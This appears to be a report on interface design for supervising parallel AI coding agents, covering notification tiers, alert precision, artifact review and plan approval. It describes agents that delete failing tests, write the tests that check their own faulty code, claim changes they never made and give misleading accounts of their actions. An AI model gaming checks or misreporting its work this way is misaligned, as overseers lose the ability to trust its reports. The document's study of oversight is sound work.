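The developer would probably restart the download first, which takes a few seconds, and then turn to the failing tests, because the export button depends on them. Some boards would also send an alert about the stalled agent.

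Most of the gain over the terminal list comes from two facts on the cards: the time since the last action and the test results. With columns alone, under Replit's documented rules, the invoice tests and the broken export would both be in Ready, since a task moves there when it finishes building. The login bug would be in Active beside the dark theme. The developer would have to open the export task and read its test output, as Replit recommends, to discover the failures.

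Neither display reveals the tax error in the invoice tests, but counting new tests separately at least shows that the agent wrote some of the tests used to check its own work.

### What "done" can mean

"Done" may mean that the agent reports it has finished, that automatic checks have passed, or that a person has accepted the work. Any of these can be true without the others. The agent reports that the invoice export is finished, but the export fails its checks. A half-built feature can pass every test if no test covers the missing half, and a developer can accept a change that nobody has tested. A single status can't represent these combinations, so each card needs separate marks for the agent's report, the checks, and a person's acceptance.

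Of these tools, GitHub most clearly separates the agent's status, the results of automatic checks and the decision to merge, because its agents deliver work as pull requests. GitHub (2026) says that pull requests from its desktop app go through the team's existing checks and merge requirements, and the agent's own report can't replace these. But the protection depends on what the team requires. In a repository with no tests and no compulsory review, the person deciding whether to merge has little to go on except the agent's report. The information can also be spread across screens. In the app's technical preview, GitHub put check results under "My work" and agent sessions under a separate heading.

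The Codex app distinguishes finished threads from merged pull requests, but its badge for an open pull request doesn't show whether the checks passed, and work that never becomes a pull request has no badge. The terminal's "unread" mark shows whether the user has opened the result. Even a glance clears the mark, so a list with no unread marks may still include work the user hasn't reviewed.

Replit separates finished work from applied work, but its documentation doesn't describe any check that a task must pass before it enters Ready. Users can also choose to have the agent's plan accepted automatically, the result applied as soon as it is ready, or both. With both options selected, a task can go from draft to the main version without anyone reading the plan or the code.

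In Google's tutorial, the task ends when the agent sends a message that it has completed the work, after testing and verifying it. Google argues that artifacts such as screenshots close the "trust gap", because the agent has to produce proof that a bug is fixed. A screenshot is better than a bare claim because a person can inspect it. But the agent that did the work also produced the proof, and the message alone doesn't show whether any independent check has run.

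Even a merged pull request is weaker evidence of human acceptance than it appears. Groth, who works alone, reports that 662 pull requests were merged in five days for one of his products. He could have spent about three and a half minutes reading each one if he had done nothing else for eight hours a day. In his setup, a fresh agent reviews the code, so "merged" doesn't mean that a person has read it. Similarly, each commit, or saved change, from GitHub's cloud agent links to the session log and lists the person who started the task as co-author, but it doesn't record who checked the work.

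## Notification tiers: deciding when an agent should interrupt

A task board helps only while someone is looking at it. A developer reading a pull request won't see a card move to "needs a person", so some messages have to reach the developer another way, such as a sound, a desktop banner or a phone message. If five agents sent every message that way, the developer would have little time for the pull request. Designers can instead sort messages into notification tiers, each with a set urgency and channel.

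### Six tiers

| Tier | Trigger | Channel | What the agent does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | A routine step, such as reading a file | The trace | Carries on |
| Status change | The session enters a new state, or a check gives a new result | The card on the board | Carries on, unless the run is over |
| Batched digest | Results that need a person but lose little by waiting, such as finished tasks | One combined message at a break in the developer's work | Starts a queued task or stays idle |
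| Question that can wait | A choice only the person can make, while other work remains | A mark on the card and an entry in a list of questions | Works on parts that don't depend on the answer |
| Approval request | An action that needs permission, such as installing a package | A desktop or phone notification that shows the exact action | Waits |
| Automatic stop | A rule detects likely serious harm, such as an attempt to delete a shared database | An urgent alert, repeated until someone responds | Nothing, because the software has halted it |

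A message's tier must be able to change while the message waits. Suppose the agent building the invoice export can't tell whether cancelled invoices belong in the file. It can put the question on its card and keep writing the rest of the export. If it guesses an answer to continue, the card should show the guess so the developer can see what depends on it. Once the agent can do nothing more without the answer, the question should move to the more urgent channel used for approval requests.

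An agent that doesn't recognise an action as risky may not ask for approval, so the software also needs its own rules for halting a session. It halts the session before alerting the developer, so the harm doesn't grow while they look for the right window. But every false stop idles an agent and alarms the developer, so this tier suits only a short list of actions.

None of the tiers would have helped with the faulty invoice tests, which would go into the digest beside work that is sound.

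### How existing tools divide messages

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, uses three types of message. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) illustrates them with an email assistant. In a "notify" message, the agent flags something it can't act on, such as a document that needs the user's signature. In a "question", it asks for information it lacks, such as whether the user wants to go to a conference. In a "review", it proposes an action, such as sending an email, and waits for the user to approve it, edit it or say what to change.

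These types describe what the person has to do, but not how soon. A contract that expires tonight and one that expires next month would both produce a notify message. LangChain first sent its messages through Slack, where users easily lost track of unanswered ones. It then built Agent Inbox, which lists everything awaiting a response. When it launched in January 2025, the inbox sorted items only by time, although Chase expected to add sorting by priority.

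Coding agents make somewhat different distinctions. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample settings for Codex, lists two desktop alerts for the terminal version, one when the agent finishes its turn and one when it requests approval. Users can choose to receive only one of them. By default, alerts appear only when the terminal window is out of focus, so users aren't alerted about a session they are already reading. A turn that ends with a question presumably triggers the same alert as one that ends with finished work, so the user has to open the session to find out which.

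Another Codex setting controls how often the agent asks for approval. In the strictest mode, it asks before running anything except read-only commands known to be safe. In the default mode, the model decides when to ask, and in a mode that OpenAI labels risky, it never asks. Users can also send eligible requests to an automatic reviewer. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes the approval policy together with a sandbox, a restricted environment that typically confines the agent to the current workspace. A tight sandbox lets the agent ask less often because fewer of its actions can do harm.

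Users of Anthropic's Claude Code could build notification tiers themselves with hooks, which are commands attached to events in a session. A hook can silently log every command the agent runs, or it can check an action beforehand and allow it, refuse it or ask the user to decide. If several hooks return different decisions, the most restrictive one applies. Another hook runs when the agent is waiting for input or permission. Permission requests and finished turns have separate notification types, so a user could give the requests a sound and the finished turns a silent banner.

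Neither company's notification settings include a digest or a way to rank messages from different sessions. Ranking would be difficult anyway, because a message's type only partly indicates its urgency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes an imagined personal assistant that picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the family messages can come later. But if the family messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first.

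### The expected-cost rule

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel 2013, originally 1999) gives the general rule that software should interrupt when the expected harm from delay exceeds the expected harm from interruption. The paper deals with email at Microsoft, but the reasoning also applies to agents.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has misread its task, and that the mistake would cause 60 minutes of rework by the time the developer noticed it unprompted. Waiting adds an average of 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes of rework. If an interruption takes 3 minutes, including the time to get back into the earlier work, the agent should interrupt. At a 4% chance, waiting adds only 2.4 minutes on average, so the message should wait.

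The comparison depends on when the developer would have looked anyway. When the loss grows at a steady rate, the paper's formula reduces to:

net value of an alert = rate of loss × time until the next unprompted look − cost of interruption

Suppose each minute an agent sits idle is as bad for the developer as losing 12 seconds of their own time, and an interruption takes 3 minutes. If the developer won't look at the board for another 30 minutes, an alert saves the equivalent of 6 minutes and is worth sending. If they will look in 10 minutes, the alert saves only 2 minutes and isn't worth sending. Developers who check the board often therefore need fewer alerts.

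How much an interruption disrupts someone also varies, and the software can only estimate it. Horvitz and colleagues average the disruption over the states a person might be in, weighted by how likely each one is. If a developer loses 8 minutes when interrupted during a difficult review and 1 minute between tasks, and there is a 60% chance that they are in the review, the expected loss is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 minutes. Their models estimated the person's state from calendar entries, keyboard and mouse activity, and sound in the office.

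The same reasoning supports the digest. Hearing about each of ten finished tasks now might be worth one minute of the user's time, so none justifies a 3-minute interruption. One message listing all ten is worth 10 minutes and might take 5, including the extra reading time. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up the values can overstate the benefit when messages are related, as when three agents report the same broken test.

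The numbers are hard to find. In one check, the email system's urgency scores for 200 messages correlated closely (0.9) with scores assigned by hand, but only one author had assigned them, and the paper doesn't measure whether the alerts helped anyone work. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes research on phone users which concluded that a model of how disruptive interruptions are has to be personal, because one person may not mind interruptions at work that another finds very disruptive. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a forecasting system that asks users to put a dollar value on being interrupted at each level of availability.

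A developer could name such a price, but would struggle to estimate how likely an agent is to have misread a task. Fixed tiers build in a rough estimate. For example, an approval request goes to the desktop because the interface's designer expects that a blocked agent usually does more harm than an interruption, though that expectation will sometimes be wrong.

### When most alerts are false

Software that watches for trouble has to decide which events to flag. Alert precision is the share of its alerts that point to a real problem, and it can be low even when the detector seems good. Suppose five agents produce 200 suspicious events in a day, such as repeated commands or edits to unexpected files, and 4 of these are real problems. A detector catches 90% of the real problems and wrongly flags 10% of the other events:

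- real problems flagged: 0.90 × 4 = 3.6
- false alarms: 0.10 × 196 = 19.6
- precision: 3.6 / 23.2 = 16%

The developer receives about 23 alerts, and roughly five in six are false. Even if the detector caught all four problems, only 17% of the alerts would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 65%.

Even the original detector seems worth having under the expected-cost rule. If each problem leads to 60 minutes of rework, the average alert saves about 9 minutes and takes up 3. But this assumes that the developer reads the twenty-third alert as carefully as the first. When most alarms turn out to be false, people may respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. Even careful developers may start dismissing these alerts unread, because five out of six are false.

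Fatigue can make a less sensitive detector the better choice. If the developer opens only half of the 23 alerts, picked roughly at random, they will find 1.8 of the four problems on average. A detector that catches 60% of problems but wrongly flags 1% of other events would raise about four alerts a day. A developer who opened all of them would find 2.4 problems on average.

At 3 minutes each, the 20 false alarms in this example also use up an hour of the developer's day.

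### Choosing the moment

Software can still choose when to deliver a message it has decided to send. The usual advice is to wait until the person finishes a step, when they have less to hold in mind. Adamczyk and Bailey tested this in *If Not Now, When?* (2004). They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark the boundaries between steps. Then 16 students edited documents, summarised short videos and searched the web while a full-screen window sometimes interrupted them with a news item and a multiple-choice question. The researchers timed some interruptions for moments they had predicted would be good, such as just after a correction, and others for moments they had predicted would be bad, such as in the middle of typing. The rest came at random points.

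The students found interruptions at the good moments less annoying and frustrating than those at the bad moments, and felt less time pressure. They also rated the software 43% more respectful of their work. The paper reports a 56% difference in annoyance, but describes it in one place as a fall from the worst moment and in another as a rise from the best. A 56% rise would correspond to a fall of only 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

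Timing made no significant difference to how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them. The experiment could have missed small delays, since it had 16 participants and its log recorded only whole seconds. Part of the effect on mood may have come from the size of the window, which covered the video during the bad moments.

Other experiments did find effects on performance. Bailey and Konstan (2006) interrupted people during and between six kinds of task, including adding, counting and reading, and found that interruptions between tasks harmed performance less. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* mentions a study in which people programming a video recorder resumed work soonest when interrupted just before a new stage.

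The relevant boundaries are those in the supervising developer's own work, because an agent can finish or get stuck while the developer is halfway through a review. The software can detect when the developer accepts a change, sends one back or submits a new instruction, and could deliver messages then. If a review takes 4 minutes and a message arrives at a random point during it, holding the message until the end delays it by 2 minutes on average. This delay seems acceptable for most questions and finished tasks, but too long when an agent is still doing damage.

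Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) report the closest test with an AI programming assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?*. They built Codellaborator, a GPT-4 assistant that can offer help or edit code without being asked. Eighteen computer science students each used three versions to write small Python programs, with up to 30 minutes per program. The first version responded only to requests, the second also acted unprompted, and the third added a visible cursor for the assistant and conversations attached to specific lines of code.

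The assistant stepped in unasked 398 times. The students took up 53% of these interventions and ignored or failed to notice 35%, while the remaining 12% disrupted their work. Results varied with what had triggered the help:

- The students engaged with 73% of the interventions that followed a multi-line change and 67% of those that followed running the program, both of which are natural boundaries.
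- They also engaged with 69% of those that followed a written comment, but some used comments as notes to themselves and found a response distracting.
- They ignored about half of those that came when they completed a block of code. This was the most frequent trigger, and many of the messages merely acknowledged the code and offered more help.
- Help after a period of inactivity worked poorly, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking.

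The messages about completed blocks came at a boundary, which should have been a good time to interrupt, but like alerts from a low-precision detector, they often weren't useful. The study can't show whether the students were becoming fatigued, since that would require evidence that they ignored more messages over time.

Students needed about 20 seconds to make sense of each response from the two proactive versions of the assistant, compared with 35 seconds when they had to ask for help. But they rated disruption at 4.6 out of 7 for the basic proactive version and 1.6 for the one that only answered requests. The version with the visible cursor scored 3.8, not a statistically significant difference from the basic proactive version. Average completion times didn't differ significantly either. These students were writing the code themselves with one assistant, so the results may not hold for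 someone who mainly reviews code written by several agents.

### Interruption budgets

A simple way to limit interruptions is to cap the number of questions an agent can ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions per task with eight language models. The tasks covered online shopping and customer support for retail, airlines and telecom. Another language model played the customer and revealed details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents averaged 2.8 questions per session.

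The researchers measured the burden on the user as well as the number of questions. Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. A question scores well on worth only if the task needs the answer, the conversation doesn't already contain it, the agent can't look it up and the user can supply it. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they judged the one with the higher total more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties.

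| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward, on a 100-point scale | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Agents with question budgets kept 86% to 94% of their total reward, but agents that asked nothing already earned much of that reward, so the last column is more informative. It shows that an agent limited to one question lost about half of what asking could achieve. Budgets helped less in a separate test on research tasks, where they reduced the attention needed by 16% but lost 3.1 points.

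Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden of their questions by only 16%, so an enforced limit worked better than an instruction. When the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell by a further 13% with little loss of reward. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions and 5% of the most valuable. The same check without the record made results worse.

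Models differed greatly in how well they used their questions. In telecom support with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Setting the same limit for every agent would therefore block some useful questions and allow many useless ones.

A budget per task also doesn't protect a person who has many tasks, since five agents with three questions each can still interrupt 15 times. A developer with parallel sessions would need a shared budget, which requires a way to compare questions from different agents. Zhang and colleagues tested one agent at a time with simulated customers, so their results don't show how well a shared budget would work.

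None of the studies described here tested a full set of tiers with people supervising parallel agents. Adamczyk and Bailey's interruptions didn't come from agents, Pu and colleagues studied one assistant, and Ferreira reports no empirical results. The six tiers are a reasonable design, but their parts were studied separately and may interact. For example, a digest could reduce interruptions but make it easy to miss a finished task that needed quick review.

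### Whether agents should ask more or less

Those who want agents to ask more questions point to the problems that wrong assumptions cause. Chase argues that an agent that lacks information should ask instead of guessing, as a human assistant would. Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks lend this some support. Customers in these tasks had an average of seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions uncovered only 31% of them. The researchers concluded that missed requirements were a larger problem here than excess questions.

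Long unattended runs strengthen the argument, since an agent can build an hour of work on a wrong guess. They are also a reason to ask early. Just after the developer submits a task, it is still fresh in their mind and no work depends on the answer yet, so a question disrupts them little and can prevent a lot of rework.

The opposing worry is that frequent prompts train people to approve without reading. Suppose an agent makes 200 approval requests in a week and one of them is dangerous. Reading each for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes. Approving everything takes a few minutes and is the right decision 99.5% of the time, so the habit is easy to acquire. Chase says a review step lets users be sure no errant email will go out, but this is true only if they read the drafts. High approval rates in real use could mean either that people don't read the requests or that nearly all the requests are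 harmless.

The two arguments apply best to different messages. A developer has to think at least briefly about "Should cancelled invoices be in the export?" because it has no obvious default, but can answer yes to "Allow this command?" by reflex. It therefore seems sensible for agents to ask fairly freely about what the person wants and to request permission sparingly. The difference shrinks if the agent offers a recommended answer that the developer can accept with one key.

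Reducing approval requests also carries risks. Users can approve some actions in advance, but a rule that is too broad removes the protection. Anthropic warns that an approval hook with an empty filter would allow every request, including file writes and shell commands. Software can also act unless the person objects in time, as one aid in the drone study did. This spares a developer a decision when an action is easy to undo, but a developer who is away from the screen can't object in time.

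An automatic reviewer, such as the one Codex offers, could increase the share of requests reaching a person that need their attention. If it forwarded 10 of the 200 requests, including the dangerous one, the developer would have a much better reason to read each one carefully. But if it approved the dangerous request, the developer would never see it, however carefully they read the ones it forwarded.

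## Reviewing artifacts and opening further detail when needed

When an agent finishes, the developer has to judge work that probably nobody watched. Reading the whole trace would take too long, so many interfaces encourage artifact-oriented review, in which the developer checks the plan, code change, test report or screenshots and opens the trace only if something looks doubtful.

Google (2025) announced Antigravity with the advice to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", because scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious. It also promised that screenshots and walkthroughs would give users the "necessary and sufficient context" to validate the work. These artifacts are quicker to read than logs, but whether they are sufficient depends on which errors each kind can reveal.

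### What each artifact can prove

| Artifact | Claim it supports | Who makes it | Errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | How the agent understood the task and intends to do it | The agent | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it |
| Code change | Which lines differ from the earlier version | The version-control program, from files the agent edited | Effects outside the project's files, such as an altered database |
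| Test report | The program gave the expected results in the tested cases | The testing program, though the agent may have written the tests | Wrong expected results and untested cases |
| Screenshot | What one screen showed at one moment | The browser, with a page and data the agent chose | Wrong results for other data |
| Recording | One sequence of steps worked once | The browser or a screen recorder, on a route the agent chose | Failures on other routes |
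| Written walkthrough | What the agent reports having done and checked | The agent | Anything the agent misunderstood or left out |

An independent program can accurately record evidence that the agent chose badly. The report on the invoice tests correctly showed that every test passed, but the agent had copied the expected values from faulty code. Likewise, a screenshot shows exactly what was on the screen, but the agent chose which customer's invoice to open.

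Some errors show up only when the developer compares two artifacts. If an agent deletes a test that keeps failing, the test report shows that all remaining tests pass, while the code change shows the deletion. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents may modify their own tests. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer, Steinberger, who thinks AI is generally bad at writing tests but still asks for them after each feature or fix, because writing them is likely to uncover a bug. Tests written by the agent may therefore be more useful for finding errors than for proving that none remain.

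Antigravity's agent produces a plan and a task list before coding, code changes as it works, and a walkthrough afterwards, according to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*. Willison, a programmer who tried the product, describes the plans, task lists and walkthroughs as text documents that appear automatically during the run. Real Python's *Google Antigravity* calls all the artifacts verifiable outputs that a developer can inspect independently of the logs. But a developer can verify a walkthrough only by checking it against something else, such as the code or the running program.

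The right artifact to review also depends on the requirement being checked. In a Google tutorial, the user asks for a Pomodoro timer (a clock for timed work sessions) with "a calm and aesthetic look". A screenshot is the best evidence of the look, but it can't show that the timer rings when it should.

GitHub treats a Copilot agent's session log as evidence to review alongside the agent's artifacts. When a check fails, GitHub advises finding out why before restarting the agent, because the agent may have misunderstood the requirement. It also suggests reviewing similar changes together, such as all the documentation changes in one session, so that inconsistencies stand out.

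Google's advice would save more time, while GitHub's gives the developer a better chance of learning why a change is wrong. Neither company supports its advice with figures on the errors reviewers find.

### Four layers of detail

Progressive disclosure combines the two approaches by arranging the record in layers, with the shortest first:

1. The status line gives the state of the session and the results of automatic checks, and fits on a task board's card.
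2. The summary lists each requirement with the evidence for it, followed by the assumptions the agent made.
3. The artifacts include the code change, the test report and any screenshots.
4. The full trace shows how the agent arrived at them.

Suppose each session has a summary that takes one minute to read, artifacts that take three minutes and a trace that takes 15. Reading everything for ten sessions takes 190 minutes. A developer who reads all the summaries and artifacts but opens only two traces needs 70 minutes. This saves two hours, but the developer will miss any problem that shows only in the eight unopened traces.

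Developers are more likely to open further detail when the summary, test results and trace are linked. If the summary includes a claim that refunds of shipping charges work, that claim should link to the test that checks it, and the test result should link to the point in the trace where the test ran. The developer can then check the claim in seconds and easily notice claims that have no link. Each link should also identify the code version, since a test result may be out of date.

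Software can check that a linked test exists and passes, but usually not that it supports the agent's claim. An agent might link a statement about discounts to a test that contains no discount, so a person still has to open the link.

Links also don't help when the summary omits a requirement, so the list of requirements should come from the developer's original instruction. If an agent overlooks a requirement and then writes the list itself, the list will probably omit that requirement too, and everything on it will look complete. The summary could also be a flowchart or a specification with citations instead of prose.

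### A refund calculation with passing tests

An online shop asks an agent to let customers return part of an order. The instruction contains three requirements:

- Customers can return any number of items from an order.
- The shop refunds shipping only if the whole order comes back.
- The refund for an item is the price the customer paid, after any discount.

A customer buys three lamps at $40 each with a 25% discount and pays $90. The refund for one lamp should be $30, but the agent's code refunds the list price of $40. If the customer returned all three lamps one at a time, the shop would pay back $120, which is $30 more than it received.

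All 58 tests pass because none of the test orders has a discount. The screenshot shows a $40 refund for one lamp from an undiscounted order, which is correct.

| Layer | What the developer sees | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Status line | Ready for review, 58 of 58 tests pass | No |
| Summary in prose | "Customers can return single items. Refunds use the item price." | No, because "item price" could mean either price |
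| Summary by requirement | The discount requirement, with a link to a test that has no discount | It exposes the missing evidence once the developer opens the link |
| Screenshot | A correct refund of $40 | No |
| Code change | A line that sets the refund to the list price | Yes, if the developer remembers the discount requirement |
| Full trace | The agent first used the price paid, saw an old test fail and switched to the list price | Yes, and it shows the cause |

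The code change is the first layer that contains the error itself. A developer who reads the code with the prose summary in mind could easily miss the error, because a refund based on the list price seems to match "item price". The summary by requirement gives the developer a reason to look for a discount in the code. Trying a discounted order in the running program would also reveal the error, probably within a minute.

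Even after the developer has found the wrong line, the trace is useful because it shows that the old test failed because its sample order contained no record of the price paid. Other tests that use the same sample may be hiding similar mistakes, so the developer should correct the sample as well as the calculation.

If the developer had never mentioned discounts, the list of requirements would not reveal the error. The error might then appear among the assumptions, but only if the agent had identified that it was making one.

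### How often summaries mislead

Reviewers of pull requests already have a summary to read, because the agent writes a description of its change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Its automatic score was based on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the kind of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions clearly didn't match the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

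The researchers also manually classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text. Links to the code would expose most of the false claims, since there would be no matching change to link to. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the list of changed files and look for ones the description doesn't explain.

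Many of these mismatches were probably easy to notice. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the code change isn't empty and that the description contains no marker of unfinished work. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80.0% of the others. They may have rejected some for unrelated reasons, but the difference remained when the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

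The refund summary would probably have scored well, because it is a suitable length and describes the right kind of change. The 1.7% therefore doesn't measure how often a plausible summary hides a wrong result.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable, finding that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their code changes. But it measured consistency by similarity of wording and meaning, and Gong and colleagues found that one measure of similarity in meaning was poor at detecting mismatches. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits but worse at summarising whole pull requests. This poses a difficulty for progressive disclosure, which depends on the summary of the whole change.

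### Approving a plan before the run

A developer can judge a plan before the agent writes any code, when a misunderstanding is still easy to correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed experienced developers who drafted plans with their agents partly to reduce later review and repair. Some also broke the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

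*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who stated what an agent should leave alone as well as what it should achieve. Some had several agents work on a plan and treated disagreements among them as signs of a gap or a weak assumption. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combines 13 observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, found mixed opinions about writing plans with agents.

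A useful plan for the refund task would specify which price the calculation uses and which discounted order will test it. If the plan were only to "calculate refunds from item prices", the developer would have too little detail to catch the misunderstanding during review.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans. The study gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three tasks started with a flawed plan and three with a good one.

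Participants trusted the flawed plans almost as readily as the good ones. Among those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each good plan. The researchers suggest that the plans seemed plausible because they had a clear structure and covered most of the task.

Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks. A flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, yet the study counted everyone who trusted it as mistaken. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Every unedited run failed as a result, but participants had to remember that rule from the tutorial to see why.

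Editing the plans did little good overall:

- In the currency task, it raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%.
- In the alarm task, which started with a good plan, success fell from between 89% and 95% to between 75% and 82%.
- Across all six tasks, the average quality of the plans fell slightly.

A good plan didn't guarantee a good result. Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 produced a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. On the trip task, the agent started with a correct plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of runs on its own, and in 22% to 23% when participants could correct its actions.

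The agent's model was already old when the study appeared, and current agents would carry out such plans far more reliably. Developers also know their own code better than these participants knew the simulation. But better models may write more convincing plans, so the remaining flaws won't necessarily be easier to spot.

In the refund example, the agent began with the price paid, as a good plan would have required, but changed its approach when a test failed. A developer who had approved such a plan would have had one more reason to believe the result was right. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on plans this way when reviewing finished work. An interface could reduce the risk of misplaced trust by showing the plan next to the result and marking where the agent departed from it.

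An interface can also make people think harder about the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before seeing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions. Another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

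The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to participants' mental load. But participants found the exercise about changing a step more helpful, so asking users which review aid they prefer may favour the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also concluded that combining exercises may not help and may even do harm. It is uncertain whether the same questions work for coding plans, but asking what the refund plan assumes about prices would at least direct attention to the right place.

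### Automated first-pass review

Software can send some faulty work back to the agent before a person looks at it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that don't require judgement. In a coding project, these might cover whether the program compiles and passes its tests, whether the change contains a password, and whether the agent deleted a test or edited a file outside its task.

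Checking a description against the code is harder. Gong and colleagues tested their mismatch score on 600 hand-labelled pull requests. About 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches, but it flagged only 55% of the mismatches in the sample. Such a filter could send some bad descriptions back to the agent, but an unflagged description could still be wrong.

Language models can look for less obvious problems. GitHub suggests asking Copilot which edge cases and tests are missing from its own work, and reports that it can often identify gaps. A developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* supports this, saying that a model almost always finds issues when it writes tests in the same conversation. In the refund task, asking about edge cases might well bring up discounts.

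An agent that reviews another agent's work may share its errors if both use the same or similar models. Models with similar training could interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "item price" in the same way. The reviewer can also pick up a misunderstanding from the first agent's summary, even if their models come from different companies.

Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a serious error. A reviewer that catches 70% of errors, whatever their cause, would leave three. If it shares the misunderstanding behind five of the errors, misses all five, and catches 70% of the rest, it would leave 6.5 on average. The developer can't tell which case applies, because every change that passes review carries the same mark.

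These numbers are invented, and GitHub doesn't report how many errors remain after Copilot checks its own work. Still, some precautions take little effort. The reviewing model can receive the original instruction and the code without the author's explanation, or write tests from the requirements before it sees the code. A model from another company may also make different mistakes.

The developer can also supply independent evidence by writing one test with a known answer, such as a $30 refund for one lamp from the $90 order. The agent's code would have failed this test immediately. The test takes a minute to write and doesn't depend on either model's interpretation of the instruction.

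### Whether reviewing the output is enough

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that someone needs to assess an agent's actions while it is running. They point out that agents can silently delete files, expose private data and give misleading accounts of their behaviour, including ones that conceal failures.

Suppose the refund agent had copied customer records to an outside service to test its calculation. The final code, test report and screenshot could all be correct without showing the copying. A reviewer who found it in the trace the next day would be too late to prevent it.

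The position paper makes a strong argument that reviewing only the output misses some errors. It doesn't establish how many, because it relies on earlier research and doesn't compare reviewers with and without the trace. Watching every run is also impractical for a developer with several agents.

Artifacts can address part of the objection by linking to specific steps in the trace, so the developer in the refund example doesn't have to read it from the beginning. The requirement links to the test, and another link from the line that uses the list price could open the step where the agent changed that line. Reading that step would explain the error.

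Opening further detail only when needed works if the artifact shows some sign of the problem. The copied records would leave no such sign, so the interface would need another artifact: a list, compiled by software, of the outside addresses contacted, the files deleted and the commands run outside the project. In a related proposal, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries of the trace with the raw record of actions.

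The list should come from the agent's actions rather than its reasoning, which may be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that 10% of the time, an agent gave the wrong reason for what it had done, while sounding very confident. Even an accurate list arrives too late to prevent irreversible harm, so dangerous actions still need an approval request or an automatic stop.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt they are enough. Explanations can mislead reviewers, and no display can give a tired or inexperienced reviewer the judgement the work requires. The researchers suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. The shop could occasionally replace the price paid with the list price in a finished change, then restore the correct version before the change reached customers. If reviewers kept accepting the faulty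 version without opening the link for the discount requirement, the shop would know its layers of detail weren't working.

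## What people say about supervising agents: interviews and field deployments

Researchers have also asked people how they supervise agents in their own work. Interviews are good evidence of habits and of complaints about problems that developers usually notice eventually, such as an agent left waiting for an answer. They are a poor way to estimate how much faulty work gets through, because people can't report errors they missed.

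### Developers with several sessions

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers in June 2026, all of whom worked in Microsoft's research organisation. Seven were doctoral students on internships, and the others were software engineers, senior researchers and engineering managers. Each interview lasted an hour, and the interviewers invited the developers to share their screens and walk through a real project.

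On average, the developers estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time on parallel sessions, 48.6% on a single AI session and 6.1% coding without AI. These figures are self-reported rather than logged, and they varied widely. Three developers put their parallel share at 80% or more.

The developers most often ran three sessions at once. They typically started another session because they didn't want to sit idle while an agent worked. But one developer, who ran five or six at once, described being almost constantly busy answering agents' questions or trying to redirect them.

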